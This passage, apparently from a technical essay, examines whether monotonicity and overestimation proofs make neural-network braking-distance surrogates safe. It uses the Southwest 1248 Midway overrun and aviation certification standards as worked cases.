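The lower bound is weak because it leaves out the reaction time. Adding 1 s of reaction time raises the bound to 40.4 m at 20 m/s, and the half-distance estimator then fails. But even this stronger bound, combined with a minimum slope, would allow an unsafe estimator. An estimator that returns the true distance minus 8 m gives 41.1 m at 20 m/s, which satisfies the stronger bound, as do its estimates at every higher speed on the same road. Its slope is also exactly right. Yet a driver who relies on it with an obstacle 41.1 m away would hit the obstacle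 at more than 10 m/s.

Useless networks can also satisfy the other families of properties. A network with a constant output is monotone and symmetric, and one that predicts that nothing ever moves conserves energy. Engineers can at least exclude constants by requiring the network to respond to its inputs. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues give the example of checking whether some input makes a cooling tower controller command a fan speed within a given range. A controller stuck at a speed outside that range fails. The half-distance estimator would pass such a test, because it can produce any distance if the car is fast enough.

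### Monotonicity together with error checks

Monotonicity becomes much more valuable when an engineer can also compare the estimate with the true distance at a limited number of speeds. Let d(v) be the true distance and f(v) the estimate, and suppose that neither ever falls as the speed v rises. The engineer chooses grid speeds v₀ < v₁ < v₂ and so on, and checks that the estimate at each grid speed is at least the true distance at the next one. For every speed v between vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁, it follows that

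f(v) ≥ f(vᵢ) ≥ d(vᵢ₊₁) ≥ d(v).

The left inequality holds because the network is monotone, the middle one because of the check, and the right one because the true distance is monotone. The estimate is therefore never too short at the untested speeds between grid speeds. The half-distance estimator and the one that is 8 m short both fail the check.

With grid speeds 1 m/s apart, the estimate at 20 m/s must be at least the true distance at 21 m/s, which is 53.1 m, so it is at least 4.0 m too long. With a spacing of 0.1 m/s, the estimate at 20 m/s is at least 0.39 m too long. Comparing the estimate with the true distance at the same grid speed would not be enough, because an estimate that is right at 20 m/s and then stays flat until 21 m/s would pass at 20 m/s but be 4 m short just before 21 m/s.

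With several inputs, the engineer checks boxes instead of grid points. The engineer orders each input so that a higher value means a longer distance, then compares the estimate at a box's lowest corner with the true distance at its highest corner. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### Guaranteed overestimation

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, use this argument to train surrogates. They run the slow reference model at the highest corner of every box and use the result as the training target at the lowest corner. The network's non-negative weights make it monotone by construction, and its activation function levels off so that it can also represent functions that aren't convex. Training penalizes outputs below the target more heavily than outputs above it.

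Training alone does not guarantee that the network reaches every target, so a program checks all the targets afterwards, which is a finite task. If the network misses any, the researchers train a larger network.

Using boxes of different sizes can reduce the number of comparisons. The method starts with one box and keeps splitting until the reference changes little across each box or the box is already small. In an example with two inputs, this used 3,315 to 14,898 points, depending on the tolerance, compared with 22,500 for an even grid.

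In a test with one input, the guaranteed network with an even grid was more accurate than an ordinary network trained on targets raised by 0.5. Its root-mean-square error was 0.23, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary network. Even with the raised targets, the ordinary network still underestimated 0.5% of the test points, probably near a jump in the reference function.

The industrial test was harder. It used a six-input simulation of a physical phenomenon on an aircraft. The aircraft compares the simulated value with a threshold and launches an action if the result is safe. If the value is overestimated, the aircraft launches the action less often and never launches it when the reference would forbid it.

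| Network | Root-mean-square error | Test points not underestimated | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, targets raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone, even grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

Guaranteeing overestimation made the error almost a hundred times larger. Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application, but they give no units, so an outsider cannot judge whether they are.

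Most of the excess comes from the grid, not the network. The targets were on average 262.7 above the reference, so a network that met every target exactly would still have had an error of about that size. The grid had 150,000 points, which allows only about seven values for each of the six inputs if every input has the same number of values. Halving every step would multiply the number of points by 64 and require 9.6 million runs of a simulation that engineers already consider computationally demanding.

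The comparison with the raised targets also favours the guaranteed network. Raising the targets by 300 seems excessive for a network with a typical error of 3.3. A much smaller increase might have removed every observed underestimate, though without a proof that no others could occur.

Ducoffe describes a similar approach for the braking-distance surrogate. It adds a constant to every output, just large enough to remove all underestimates on a calibration set of 181,000 samples. A statistical inequality then shows that the shifted network underestimates on at most 4 in 10,000 new samples, with a one-in-a-billion risk that this bound is wrong because the calibration samples were unrepresentative. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to 94 with a training method that accounts for the shift, and to 112 or more with other methods.

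This limit is an average over the distribution that produced the samples, so all of the permitted underestimates could fall among landings with several burst brakes, when a correct warning matters most. Ducoffe points out that certification authorities require a domain wider than actual operations. If the samples cover that domain evenly, the average does not describe ordinary landings either.

The slides also describe a formal alternative: a verifier computes bounds on the difference between the network and the reference over whole boxes of inputs. This method requires the reference, but not the network, to be monotone. The bounds for Airbus's network showed that its estimates were very conservative, and Ducoffe suggests using the bounds to make the estimates less so.

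Ducoffe also requires monotonicity, but it is not clear what this adds if the network already overestimates everywhere. Suppose a crew enters a brake state x′ that is worse than the real state x. If the network f always overestimates the reference d, then f(x′) ≥ d(x′), and if d is monotone, d(x′) ≥ d(x). The estimate is therefore long enough even if the network is not monotone. Monotonicity would still prevent contradictory advice to a crew comparing two options. It matters more when the overestimation guarantee is only statistical, because random samples can miss a narrow dip in the network's estimates.

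All of these methods measure safety against a reference model. If the reference underestimates the distance needed on a snowy runway, a network that predicts a longer distance than the reference may still predict one that is too short.

### The landing computer at Chicago Midway

On 8 December 2005, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed in snow at Chicago Midway International Airport, ran off the end of the runway and hit a car on the road outside, killing a child in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), examines in detail the laptop program the crew used to estimate the landing distance.

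The program was conventional software with no neural network, so the accident shows how an estimate of this kind can mislead people without any fault in training.

Pilots who had landed earlier reported good or fair braking on the first half of the runway and poor braking on the second. The program did not accept mixed reports, so the first officer entered "fair" and "poor" separately. The program calculated that the aircraft would stop 560 feet before the end of the runway with fair braking and 40 feet before it with poor braking. The airline allowed a landing with any positive margin.

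Three features of the program made these margins more favourable than the pilots realized:

- The tailwind was 8 knots, and the screen showed 8 knots. For poor braking, however, the program used 5 knots, the airline's limit for landing in those conditions. With the real wind, the margin would have been −260 feet.
- The calculation assumed that the engines' reverse thrust would help to slow the aircraft. The pilots thought that it did not, and expected reverse thrust to give them several hundred feet more.
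- The airline's performance data were less cautious than Boeing's. With Boeing's data and the real wind, the aircraft would have stopped 260 feet beyond the end of the runway with fair braking and 2,070 feet beyond it with poor braking.

The crew also made mistakes. The airline's manual required pilots to use the worse of two braking reports, and it forbade landing with poor braking and more than 5 knots of tailwind. The pilots knew the wind limit but not the rule about mixed reports. They were using automatic brakes for the first time and did not start to deploy reverse thrust until about 15 seconds after touchdown. The NTSB names this delay as the probable cause and concludes that prompt, sustained maximum reverse thrust would have stopped the aircraft on the runway. Four of the airline's other 737s had landed and stopped there in the previous 21 minutes.

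### Which of these causes a property could have touched

Checking that the output fell within a plausible range would not have flagged the estimate. The aircraft touched down at about 68 m/s over the ground. With a friction coefficient of 1, its tyres alone could stop it in about 240 m (780 feet). The program also allowed 1,500 feet before touchdown, so a physical lower bound would be about 2,300 feet. Based on the runway length of 5,826 feet shown on the display, the estimate for poor braking was 5,786 feet. This was well above the lower bound, as the output of a half-distance estimator might also be.

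Monotonicity gives a more interesting result. The screen showed margins for three levels of automatic braking, apparently from gentlest to hardest. The NTSB reproduces both screens, with the margins in feet.

| Braking report | Gentlest braking | Medium braking | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −810 | 350 | 560 |
| Poor | −730 | −30 | 40 |

With the gentlest braking, the margin is 80 feet better on the more slippery runway. This violates monotonicity, though the NTSB does not remark on it. The airline's tailwind limits are a likely explanation. The airline allowed 10 knots of tailwind in fair braking conditions, so the program could use the actual 8 knots, but it reduced the wind to 5 knots for poor conditions. Gentle braking needs little grip, so the lower wind figure could outweigh the worse surface.

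A verifier comparing runway conditions could have returned this pair as a counterexample, and a developer who looked for its cause might have found the hidden wind limit. The NTSB concludes that the pilots might have diverted if they had seen the margin for the actual wind, or if they had known that the margin already included reverse thrust. But the crew chose the hardest braking, and in that column the margin changes in the right direction.

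Checking that the margin is monotonic in wind would have found no violation, because the margin for poor braking stops changing above 5 knots, and monotonicity allows that. The 3 knots left out accounted for 300 feet, so requiring a minimum slope would have caught the flat part.

Comparing the estimate with Boeing's data would have found the largest error. For poor braking, Boeing's data give a landing distance of 7,896 feet, 2,110 feet more than the estimate. The wind limit accounts for 300 feet of the difference and the airline's data for the other 1,810. According to the NTSB, Boeing's data gave negative margins even for fair braking, which would have required the crew to divert. An overestimation property would therefore have been the most useful one, but only if its reference was Boeing's data, because a surrogate that provably overestimated the airline's own program could still have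 reproduced the error.

No property of the estimator would have helped the pilots choose which braking report to enter, corrected their belief about reverse thrust, or made them deploy it sooner. The table of causes classes these problems as wrong inputs, misuse of the output, and conditions the calculation did not cover.

We cannot tell from one accident how common each cause is, and this one stands out because the investigators examined the program so closely. But it is not the only case of people misunderstanding such a device. After a cargo aircraft crashed at Newark in 1997, the NTSB warned that confusion about calculated landing distances could lead crews to misjudge how much runway they had left.

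AIN (2007), an aviation news outlet, reported that the board urgently recommended requiring crews to assess the landing distance before every landing and add at least 15%. At Midway, this would have raised the estimate for fair braking from 5,266 to 6,056 feet, more than the available runway, so the crew would have had to divert. A 15% margin would not have corrected the estimate for poor braking, since Boeing's figure was 36% higher. Like the constant shift for the surrogate, the margin covers small errors of many kinds without anyone having to identify their causes.

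### What certification asks for

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how aviation certification usually starts with the aircraft and its functions, then moves to the software. Engineers first use the ARP4754 guideline to decide how critical each function is and how often it may fail. For a function such as flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours. Those decisions determine the software's requirements under the DO-178 standard.

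A monotonicity proof cannot be used as a failure rate in this scheme. For example, the share of comparisons in which the Airbus network violates monotonicity does not convert into failures per flight hour.

The statistical guarantee for the shifted surrogate at least gives a probability of underestimation, but 4 in 10,000 is far above the one in a billion required for flight control. Demonstrating one in a billion by sampling, with the same confidence, would take about 20 billion samples without a single underestimate. The requirement for a braking estimator may well be less strict, since an underestimate does not cause an overrun by itself.

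A proved property can offer evidence against unintended behaviour. The standard software checks that Cofer described cannot provide this evidence for neural networks. A dip in a braking estimate is an example of such behaviour, and a monotonicity proof shows that no dip exists anywhere in the domain, for the inputs that the property covers.

Regulators have accepted this role in principle. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) reports that EASA, in its first guidance on machine learning for what it calls Level 1 applications, advocates formal methods as a way to show compliance. Vidot also presents the bounds on the violated share as complying with that guidance.

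The maintenance study also shows how little such evidence can reveal about the hazard. Its networks estimate the stress in 81 parts of an aircraft structure from 216 loads. Structural specialists helped to set a stability requirement that if every load changes by up to 5%, each estimated stress may change by at most 5%, or by at most 1 unit if the stress is small. One prototype violated the requirement at 442 of 1,000 test points, and the verifiers proved that it held at the other 558. This result is useful for improving the network, but the same network with all its outputs halved would satisfy the requirement at least as easily, and maintenance staff would believe that the structure had carried half its real stress.

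The aviation standard for machine learning has taken longer than planned. It has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983, because the European standards body EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International are writing it together. Their committee began in 2019, and EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish by the end of 2025. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the new target. EUROCAE also plans to publish a separate document with supporting information in June 2027.

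Other industries have even less guidance. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for industrial processes, does not address neural networks in safety systems. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) discusses ways to check safety properties of road vehicles but contains no mandatory requirements.

Fink and colleagues find a recommended order of work in newer standards. A safety engineer first analyses the risks and writes a general requirement, a control engineer makes it specific, and a specialist in formal methods turns it into something a verifier can check. They usually have to repeat these steps several times. A property that comes from a physical law enters at the last step, so someone has to work backwards to find which risk it addresses. Otherwise, the proof may be correct but have no place in the safety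 argument.

Levy and Perl would rather have a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and then use statistical tests to show that a system stays below it. This connects the evidence directly to the system-level requirement. But the tests assume certain scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. On small collision-avoidance networks, the tests' estimates were within 1% of exact results. If that means one percentage point, they are too coarse to support a claim about one failure in a billion.

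### Whether anyone claims that the properties are complete

Defenders of physical properties can reply that nobody claims these properties cover the whole hazard. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* recommends explicitly partial specifications, and Ducoffe does not rely on monotonicity alone. On this view, an estimator that returns half the true distance shows only that more than one kind of evidence is needed.

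The reply is mostly, but not entirely, right about what researchers write. Gauffriau and colleagues conclude that their method keeps predictions in an area that "preserves the safety of a system" and frees engineers from a long and costly testing phase. Their theorem shows that the surrogate never falls below the reference on the stated domain. It does not establish whether the reference or the inputs are right, or what the aircraft does with the surrogate's output. They do acknowledge that the method suits only some functions, and in their application the engineers had decided that overestimation was the safe direction, but their conclusion is still worded more strongly than the theorem supports.

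The reply also leaves open how partial the evidence is. An applicant might prove that an estimator is monotone in speed, weight, runway condition and brake condition. All four proofs exclude the same cause, a dip, and the half-distance estimator passes every one of them. This matters in practice because Ducoffe's ordinary surrogate underestimated the distance more often than not, and making it monotone would not by itself have lengthened its estimates.

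The reply is sound if the applicant names separate evidence for each cause. For the stopping-distance estimator, monotonicity could cover dips, and comparison with a trusted reference could cover general underestimation. Sensor checks would have to deal with wrong inputs, and a monitor would have to deal with conditions outside the domain. Display design and crew training would have to address misuse. Each item can then fail on its own, and a reviewer can see which one is missing. At Midway, the airline had a rule for mixed braking reports and a wind limit that together would have prevented the landing, but it had not made sure its pilots knew how to apply them.
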